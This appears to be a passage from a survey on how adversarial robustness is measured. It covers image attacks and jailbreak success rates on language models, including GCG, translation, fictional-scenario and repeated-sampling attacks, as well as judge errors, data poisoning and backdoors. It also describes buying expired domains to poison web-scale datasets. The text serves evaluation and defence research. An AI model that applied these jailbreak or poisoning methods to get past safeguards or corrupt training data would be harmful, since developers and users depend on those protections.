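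Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7% of the whole test set, no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

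Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The average person would score 90.46% on the full set, assuming that people correctly classify every image the network did. This is close to the predicted limit, but ratings from three members of the research team are weak evidence for such a precise match. The network's corrected score is also slightly too high, because the raters removed images only from among its mistakes. AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so other networks' scores can't be corrected by removing the same 727.

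### More classes and other kinds of image

CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, divided into 100 classes instead of 10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tested the same training methods on both. The best method with results for both datasets had 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Part of the drop comes from lower accuracy on unattacked images, which fell from 93.4% to 73.6%. But the attack also succeeded on a larger share of the images the network had classified correctly, 42% on CIFAR-100 compared with 24% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 gives an attacker more wrong classes to aim for and the network a tenth as many training images per class, and this comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

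ImageNet scores aren't directly comparable with CIFAR scores, because researchers usually let attacks change each ImageNet pixel by only half as much. A leading ImageNet network had 58.3% robust accuracy in Wang's tests with changes of up to 4/255, but that doesn't mean ImageNet is easier than CIFAR-100.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, a 2024 comparison of natural and medical images, links robustness to label sharpness, which is high when very similar images can have different labels. Networks trained on medical datasets with sharper labels tended to degrade more under attack. The experiments used a single-step attack, so they are weak evidence about the worst case.

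### Testing on images from another source

Ding and colleagues retrained their networks for every version of the data, but a deployed network usually has to handle new kinds of image without retraining. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust networks in this situation, using photographs from other collections and images with added noise, blur, fog and similar faults.

On changed test data, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained for the maximum norm, and by 27 points for ImageNet networks. The drop for the CIFAR-10 networks was much larger with fog (30 points) and altered contrast (32 points).

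The ranking of the networks mostly survived. For CIFAR-10 photographs from other collections, a straight line fits the results almost perfectly:

$$\text{robust accuracy on new photographs}\approx 0.64\times\text{standard robust accuracy}-6.3$$

Standard scores of 70% and 50% thus become about 39% and 26%. The better network still leads, but by 13 points instead of 20. A standard test set is therefore much better for ranking two networks by robustness than for predicting how robust either will be in use.

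One exception is a defence that lost 46 points of robust accuracy when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, compared with an average loss of 9. It fell from 22nd place to 57th in their overall ranking, which also includes unfamiliar attacks.

### Tables of data

The choice of data is even less standardized for models that work on tables, such as those that assess loans or detect fraud. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that used 61 datasets in total, more than half of which appeared in only one study. Twelve studies used a single dataset and 22 used two. Differences between the studies' results may therefore come from the data as much as from the attacks.

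Some of the datasets come from tasks that no one would plausibly attack. One contains measurements of iris flowers published in 1936, and another contains wine ratings. These datasets can be useful for checking that an attack works, but success on them isn't evidence of a threat to a real system, such as a bank's. Old data on network intrusions have a different problem, because both normal traffic and attacks have changed since the data were collected.

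Most of the studies also borrowed distance measures from image research, and these depend on how the table is scaled. If a study rescales incomes to run from 0 to 1 and the highest is €100,000, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change an income by up to €5,000. Adding one person who earns €1 million raises this limit to €50,000 for every applicant.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) evaluates more than 200 models on a common set of five use cases in finance, healthcare and security. This makes the models easier to compare, but five use cases can't represent every kind of tabular data.

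### Sampling error

Even with a suitable dataset, the score depends on which images happen to be in the test. If a model has robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points with 100 images, 4.4 with 500, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. The same calculation applies to attack success rates, including those measured on sets of harmful prompts. The margin covers only the error from randomly sampling test examples, not the error from using a weak attack.

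Pintor and colleagues used 100 images, which was enough for their purpose because repairing the attacks often lowered accuracy by more than 60 points. But 100 images would be far too few to distinguish a defence with 48% accuracy from one with 52%.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 images withstands an attack, it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, which handles such cases better, runs from 0% to 3.7%. *ARMOR++* (2026), which tests attacks on detectors of fake images, uses this interval with about 700 images per dataset. Each attack ran three times, but the calculation counts each image once, using the majority result. Treating the three runs as separate images would have made the interval about 1.7 times too narrow.

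Researchers often test on part of a dataset because attacks take a lot of computation. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), accuracy without an attack was about 2 percentage points lower on a subset of 200 CIFAR-10 images than on 500 images or all 10,000. A difference of that size is normal for 200 images, but it would mislead anyone who compared the result with another paper's score on the full set.

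*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) proposes a way to estimate robust accuracy on a full test set by attacking only a small sample. The tester attacks 500 random images and uses the results to choose a threshold for the logit margin, the gap between the network's top two scores. The estimate is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above the threshold. The method accurately estimated AutoAttack results for the robust networks in the study. It works only if images with larger margins are also harder to attack, and if the attack on the 500 images was strong enough.

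### Comparing two models on the same images

A difference between two models can be much more certain than either score, provided both face the same images. A difficult set of images lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. The only images that matter for the comparison are those that one model gets right under attack and the other gets wrong. If model A alone is right on $b$ images and model B alone on $c$, then

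$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Wang's paper proposes a new final layer for existing robust networks and tests it on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 2,500 images. The new layer raised one network's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.9%. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 2,500 images, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.5 points, and the 1.6-point gain could easily be chance.

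On the same images, the new layer was right 40 more times than the old one. If it corrected 50 of the old layer's errors and made 10 new ones, the margin of error is only 0.6 points and the improvement is clear. If it corrected 270 and made 230 new ones, the margin is 1.8 points and the improvement is doubtful. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so a paper needs to report both counts. Because the rest of the network stayed frozen here, a small number of changed answers is more likely.

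McNemar's test uses these counts to calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction. It assumes that the two models are equally robust, so each image on which they differ is equally likely to favor either one. Wang's smallest gain was 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, or about 10 images. If that came from 10 gains and no losses, the probability would be 0.2%, compared with about 10% for 20 gains and 10 losses. *ARMOR++* applies this test to 12 comparisons and uses a stricter threshold because, with that many, at least one is fairly likely to look significant by chance.

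Wang also shortened the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and got scores about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The paper attributes this to the shorter attacks, but the choice of images could also explain it, since the score on a random quarter of the test set can easily differ from the full result by 1.5 points.

The shorter attacks are a bigger concern for the comparison. Wang argues that they don't affect it because every model faced the same settings, but using fewer steps may not have helped every model equally. The new layer makes abrupt decisions that hide gradients, as the paper acknowledges, and the evaluation gets around this by attacking substitute models. Attacking a substitute may take more steps than attacking the original network. If so, part of the gain would disappear under longer attacks, however many images were used.

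## How sampling, prompts and judges change language-model results

An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and fully comply the next time. The attack success rate is therefore an estimate, and it depends on the requests tested, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded.

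Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Suppose a tester tries three jailbreaks on four harmful requests. One jailbreak works on the first two requests, another only on the third, and the last only on the fourth. Four of the 12 attempts succeed, or 33%. The best single jailbreak works on 50% of the requests, and at least one jailbreak works on 100% of them.

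Papers call all of these figures the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that some papers use "Top-1" for the 50% kind and others use it for the 100% kind. Some newer work is more careful. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, uses separate symbols for the average over attempts and the any-attempt rate.

### One attempt against 392

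Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), who compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks words. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

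Generation Exploitation had many more answers to choose from than GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the model gave eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the one that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, the search ran for 500 steps, but the model then gave only one answer.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

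$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K$$

If a request works once in a hundred tries ($p=0.01$) and the test allows 392 tries ($K=392$), the chance that it succeeds at least once is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 0.98. Even at $p=0.001$, the chance is 0.32.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using the strings it found during its search. Generation Exploitation might still have done better on that test, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

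### The same average with different results

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to test whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. They used the same 100 requests and collected 49 answers to each at every setting. One of the settings is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely next word, and at high temperatures it often picks unlikely ones.

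On the 13B model, the single-sample success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 samples rose with temperature. These results partly contradict Huang and colleagues' claim that certain settings make the model more vulnerable, although the single-sample rate also rose noticeably on the 7B model.

The best-of-49 rate can rise while the average single-sample rate stays flat, because the best-of-49 rate also depends on how successes are spread across requests. Suppose that at one setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, while at another, each request succeeds 20% of the time. The single-sample rate is 0.2 at both settings. With 49 attempts per request, the rate is still 0.2 at the first setting, but it rises to $1-0.8^{49}$, which is practically 1, at the second.

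As the temperature rose, many requests to the real model became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more requests had at least a small chance of succeeding. A test that samples only once per request can't detect this change.

Tests at a temperature of zero have the opposite problem, because a model that complies once in 50 tries may look safe in them. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robustness tests of language models use this setting because it is convenient and repeatable. Deployed chatbots, however, generally sample at random.

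### Predicting the effect of more attempts

Since requests differ, the simple formula with one value of $p$ is a poor guide to what happens to a whole test set. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let $p$ vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If $n$ attempts gave a success rate of $A_n$, the prediction for $N$ attempts is

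$$A_N\approx 1-(1-A_n)\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α describes how many requests have a success chance close to zero. A small α means that many do, so the success rate rises slowly with extra attempts. If α = 0.4 and 70% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the remaining 30% would fall to about 12% after 1,000 attempts, because it is multiplied by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.4. The predicted success rate is then 88%.

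Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. But the fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and the prediction includes any mistakes the judge makes.

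The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text succeeded less often than a rival at one attempt, but more often by 15 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that wraps it in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. When the researchers limited both to five answers per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

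### Asking again as a baseline

A jailbreak that is allowed many attempts should do better than repeating the original request the same number of times. Published baselines often don't test this. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request, but reported a baseline with only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88.

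Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 unmodified requests from that study at a temperature of 2.0, and the success rate was 0.83. Most of the 17 jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on this model, so repeating the plain request appears to work better than most of them. However, the two studies used different judges, which makes the gap between 0.83 and the earlier study's 0.88 impossible to interpret. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and answers at such settings can be incoherent.

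Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. With one answer per request, none of their three judges had found any successes. With 100 answers, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. One of the researchers also read the answers and, without fixed criteria, estimated the rate at about 42%.

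Repeating a request therefore gets harmful answers out of this model, and a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. The success rate is much less certain, because estimates range from 42% to 100% on the same set of answers.

### What the judges count

The 100% came from a judge that only checks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success, even if it is incoherent. The 80% came from a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and the 50% from a language model, Qwen3-30B, that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

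Nguyen and colleagues also used the three judges to compare eight jailbreaks on three small models. The table gives average success rates over 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
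| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first according to two of the judges and last according to the third. The researchers read 50 of the translated answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had treated the request as a translation exercise instead of refusing it, so these answers contained no refusal phrases.

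No judge in the table is consistently the strictest. The trained classifier gave the fictional scenario 0%, compared with 37.3% from the Qwen3 judge, but for translation the classifier's figure was far higher. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore can't correct for a lenient judge.

The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a test by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer.

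### How judge errors bias the result

A judge can count an answer as a success in two ways. It can correctly flag a harmful answer, which happens at the true-positive rate (TPR), or wrongly flag a harmless one, which happens at the false-positive rate (FPR). If the true share of harmful answers is $a$, then on average

$$\text{measured rate}=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that two equally safe models can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, half of each model's answers are harmful, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both models. It makes different kinds of mistake on each:

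| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For model A, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For model B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and more test requests wouldn't remove it. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each model wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the two accuracies are equal.

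A judge's accuracy can also be uninformative when most attacks fail. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight judging methods on a set of answers where this was the case. One judge detected none of the successful attacks but still had an accuracy of 70.59%.

If a tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

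This gives 0.5 for both models in the table. The judge's error rates have to come from human-labelled answers, separately for each model and attack. The correction also becomes unstable if the judge is poor. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a 2-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

Judges probably make errors at different rates on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the judges they tested often mistook a harmless style of reply for a harmful one on Claude 2.1, but rarely did so on other models. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million answers, covering 25 models and ten attacks. The attack success rates based on the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

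### More attempts, more false alarms

Repeated sampling makes false positives much more damaging, because a single one makes the whole request count as a success. Suppose a request succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. On each attempt, the judge reports a success with probability 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.011. Over 100 attempts, the true chance of at least one success is 9.5%, but the judge will report at least one 67% of the time if its errors are independent.

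*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect using human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. One of these, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

The same study tested four judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers. On average, they did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Taking a vote among judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

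The near-chance accuracy describes only how judges do on difficult cases. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the test left out obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. The difficult cases still matter a great deal, because attack success rates count the flagged answers. The paper also contradicts itself on how many of the flagged answers were harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what the counts imply.

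Human labels also depend on a definition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the model partly complied, even if the instructions wouldn't work. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer. A vague, useless answer to a dangerous question could therefore count as a successful attack in one study and a failed one in the other, even if no labeller made a mistake. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge can't reliably tell whether instructions for building a bomb would produce a working one.

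Using human raters to check an automated judge can change a conclusion. Guan and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Sonnet's as safe. Beyer and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.4% of the time. Human raters judged 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Sonnet's to be safe, a gap that chance would produce 38% of the time. The automated judge had underrated both models, but Sonnet by more than twice as much. Both models faced the same requests, so a paired test might still have found a difference.

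### Requests that break no rule

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate would be misleading if the requests weren't harmful. Chu and colleagues used ten requests in each of 16 categories of forbidden use. They report that jailbreaks for political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly banned such uses.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one request would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. A model that followed the policy perfectly could answer those two and get a success rate of 20%, or 90% if it also answered the borderline ones.

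Many of the requests are worded as questions about whether the model can do something, not as instructions to do it. For example, the policy banned campaign material aimed at particular groups of voters, and one request was about whether the model could write persuasive scripts for calling constituents. A Llama 3 model replied with a generic template that a candidate for any office could have used. It responded to another request, for a set of policy proposals, by asking for more details. Whether that counts as compliance depends on what the model would have written next, but the test stopped after one reply.

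The adult content category has similar problems. It includes questions about how the subscription model of adult websites works and how to use dating apps successfully. Models often answered such requests without any jailbreak, and the success rate in some categories was between 0.8 and 0.94 on the first try. The wording of the requests suggests that models answered them because they were harmless, though the high rates could also mean that the models were very unsafe.

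The researchers used their own judgment to sort ten requests into clear, borderline and harmless, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is across all datasets. Beyer and colleagues found a related problem in AdvBench, another popular dataset, which includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend limiting tests to content that nearly every developer forbids.

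Success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has matched the categories for how hard their requests are to refuse. A higher success rate for political requests than for violent ones may only mean that the political requests were milder. The comparison would make sense if the requests were a fair sample of what real users ask in each category.

### Small details that move the score

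The collections of requests are also small. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. With 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Software errors can change an attack's measured success rate. Llama 2 begins every answer with a token (the unit of text a model reads and writes) that stands for a space. If a tester running the GCG attack forgets to allow for this token, much of the attack's search goes toward making the model start its answer differently. In Beyer and colleagues' test on 100 requests, GCG succeeded 91% of the time with the token handled correctly and 63% without. The program gave no error message, and the mistake is hard to see in the output because the space disappears when the software turns tokens back into text.

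They also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, character filter and numerical precision. The success rates ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, lowered the rate from 77% to 47%. With 100 requests, some of the smaller differences could be chance, but this drop is too large for that.

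Repeating a test exactly can be impossible even with the same model and code. Chouldechova and colleagues chose settings that should have made the model always give the same answer, but it occasionally gave a slightly different one. They suspect the cause was low-precision arithmetic or how the software split the model across several processors.

With commercial models, outsiders often don't know what they are testing. Rando and colleagues point out that developers update these models unannounced and may filter their inputs or outputs. If an attack worked in March and fails in June, the model may have become more robust, or the developer may have blocked that particular attack. Researchers can't rerun the March version to find out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly for this reason, and partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Open models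 avoid these problems, but the ones in such studies are usually small and old, so the results that are easiest to repeat come from models that matter less.

### What developers publish

Developers can test fixed versions of their own models, and some now report how success changes with the number of attempts. Anthropic did so in February 2026 for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

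Some attacks were also much harder to carry out than others. If every attack had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on each attempt, practically all would have succeeded within 200 attempts, but about a fifth had not.

One of Anthropic's system cards (reports on the testing of a new model) lists separate results for single messages, longer conversations, outside testers, adaptive attackers and a live programme that pays people for finding weaknesses. This avoids averaging an easy test with a hard one. OpenAI has used a measure called goodness@0.1, which is how safely a model behaves against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request. With 20 jailbreaks, that means the two most effective on each request. This represents a determined attacker better than an average over all 20 does, because such an attacker wouldn't bother with the weak ones. The result still depends on which jailbreaks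 are in the test.

An attack success rate also doesn't measure how a model handles harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so Beyer and colleagues want every safety result to come with a measure of needless refusals. One test of such refusals includes the harmless question of how to stab a balloon to make it pop.

### Is any of this progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, where researchers have made only slow progress in a decade. For example, researchers have no agreed way to rule out trivial attacks. An attacker could supply harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, and the answer would be harmful without revealing any new weakness.

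Searching for attacks is also harder than it is with images, because text changes in whole tokens and the attacker can't adjust it slightly the way PGD adjusts a pixel. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge will get a nearly perfect score even if it lets harmful answers through, because the two models will tend to miss the same ones.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, and real attackers never had to stay within 8/255 of the original image. This is a good reason to study unrestricted attacks, but it doesn't make the results easier to compare.

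An attacker can split a dangerous question into several that look innocent, and someone then has to decide which of the answers the model should have withheld. This complicates another objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. The reasoning is that a classifier's right answer depends on the input, since it has to call a picture of guacamole "guacamole" but never a picture of a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid giving instructions for explosives, whatever the input.

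Some researchers think layers of filters and monitoring may be enough, even if the model remains vulnerable. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but worry that complicated and secret defences are difficult for outsiders to test properly, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

Beyer and colleagues consider arguments for using imperfect tests. Small datasets make experiments easier to run, and 50 requests are enough to show that an attack nearly always works. Image generation also improved quickly while researchers were using measures with well-known flaws. These arguments are persuasive for large effects, but many papers base their claims on differences of a few points. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise make an exception for tests whose only purpose is to find examples of bad behaviour. One harmful answer that a person has checked proves that the model can produce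 it, whatever the success rate.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rando and colleagues accept that average robustness may be improving, but they see little improvement in the worst case. OpenAI's figures fit either view. If every attempt at every request has an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries a request 20 times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If the same 8.5% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, repeated attempts would not help, and the developer would know which requests to work on.

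## How assumed data decide poisoning and privacy results

Unlike the attacks discussed so far, which change the inputs to a trained model, poisoning attacks tamper with its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text, image or record was in that data. Researchers can rarely test either attack on a company's real training data, so they have to assume how much of the data a poisoner controls, or which texts a model never saw, and these assumptions often determine the result.

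Studies assume very different shares of poisoned data. Four well-known attacks on image classifiers let the attacker alter between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training images. Studies of federated learning, in which many devices train one model together, have assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the devices. An influential study of language models assumed that 0.1% of the training text was poisoned.

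### Image attacks under ordinary training

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues retested the four image attacks. Two are backdoor attacks, which make the model give a wrong answer whenever the image contains a trigger, here a small patch. The other two target a single chosen photograph and need no trigger.

Feature Collision, one of the attacks without a trigger, might aim to have a photograph of an aeroplane classified as a frog. The attacker takes correctly labelled pictures of frogs and alters each one by solving

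$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's internal description of an image, $x_t$ is the aeroplane and $x_b$ is the original frog. The first term makes the altered frog's internal description resemble the aeroplane's, and the second keeps the altered image looking like a frog to people. Training the network to classify this image as a frog tends to make it classify the aeroplane as a frog too.

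Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each attack's original conditions on CIFAR-10, then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates, most of them measured across 100 trials with randomly chosen targets.

| Condition changed | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training recipe | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
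| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Attacker builds the poisons on a different network | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

The standard recipe uses SGD, rescales the pixel values, and randomly crops and flips the training images. It lowered every attack's success rate by at least 41 percentage points. (The paper's main text gives 19% for Convex Polytope instead of 12%.) Most developers train this way for reasons unrelated to security, so the original tests overstated the danger to them. Two figures in the lower rows, 88% and 86%, are unchanged only because the original tests already met those conditions.

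The attacks without a trigger also depend on the exact target photograph. Flipping it left to right reduced Feature Collision's success rate to 7%. Someone who wants a vision system to miss their car can't rely on the camera taking the same picture they used to prepare the attack.

A poisoning attack's success can depend on the size of the training set as well as the share that is poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. Two papers that both report "1% poisoned" may therefore rank these attacks in opposite orders.

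Newer attacks did better under common conditions. With 25 poisons among 2,500 images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker knew the network and 8.5% of the time if the attacker did not. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, Witches' Brew succeeded 45% of the time on one network trained from scratch and 8% on another. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods are not a practical threat but that some recent ones are cause for concern.

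### A quarter of a billion phones

In federated learning, each device trains a shared model on its own data and sends the update to a server, which averages the updates. Google's keyboard app Gboard uses this method to predict the next word. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. At the paper's price of about $25 per device, buying them would cost over $6 billion.

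They argue that a realistic attacker could feed bad data to at most 0.1% of devices, or take full control of at most 0.01%. These limits are informed estimates based on surveys and discussions among experts, but they come from people with a stake in the technology, as two members of the team worked at Google. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, and controlling that many would cost about $2.5 million.

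The team simulated both kinds of attacker on three datasets. Their attacks were untargeted, meaning that they tried to lower the model's accuracy on everything. With plain averaging, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of devices | Full control of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

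Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust based on these results, but losses of 9 or 10 points are large. The paper is also inconsistent about the handwriting data, since its results section gives the losses as about 5 points from bad data and 2 points from full control.

The result for full control depends heavily on how many devices take part in each round of training. An attacker who controls a device can multiply its update by a huge number, so one such update is enough to ruin a plain average. If the attacker controls a share $M$ of devices and the server picks $n$ at random, then

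$$P(\text{at least one compromised device in a round})=1-(1-M)^n$$

With $M$ = 0.01% of devices compromised and 50 devices per round, as in most of the simulations, the probability that a round includes a compromised device is 0.5%, or one round in 200. According to the paper, real systems may use up to 5,000 devices per round, which would raise the probability to 39%. The scoring is also lenient because it uses the highest accuracy the model reached during training, so damage in later rounds may not count.

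The evidence for a simple defence called norm bounding is stronger. If an update is larger than a limit τ, the server shrinks it to that size before averaging:

$$u\;\rightarrow\;u\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|u\|}\Big)$$

A compromised device then can't outweigh all the others. With this defence, the attacks reduce accuracy by less than one point when a realistic share of devices is compromised, and usually even when the share is 1%. These results don't cover backdoors, which need to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a chosen example every time.

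### Buying part of a dataset

Other researchers assumed that poisoning requires more data than it does. Schwarzschild and colleagues calculated that even an attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the images, far less than most studies assumed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found that anyone could buy control of 0.01% of some very large image datasets for $60 a year.

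Datasets like LAION-400M contain web addresses and captions rather than images. Users download the images themselves, often years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the same addresses. Later users then download the replacements instead of the images the maintainers saw.

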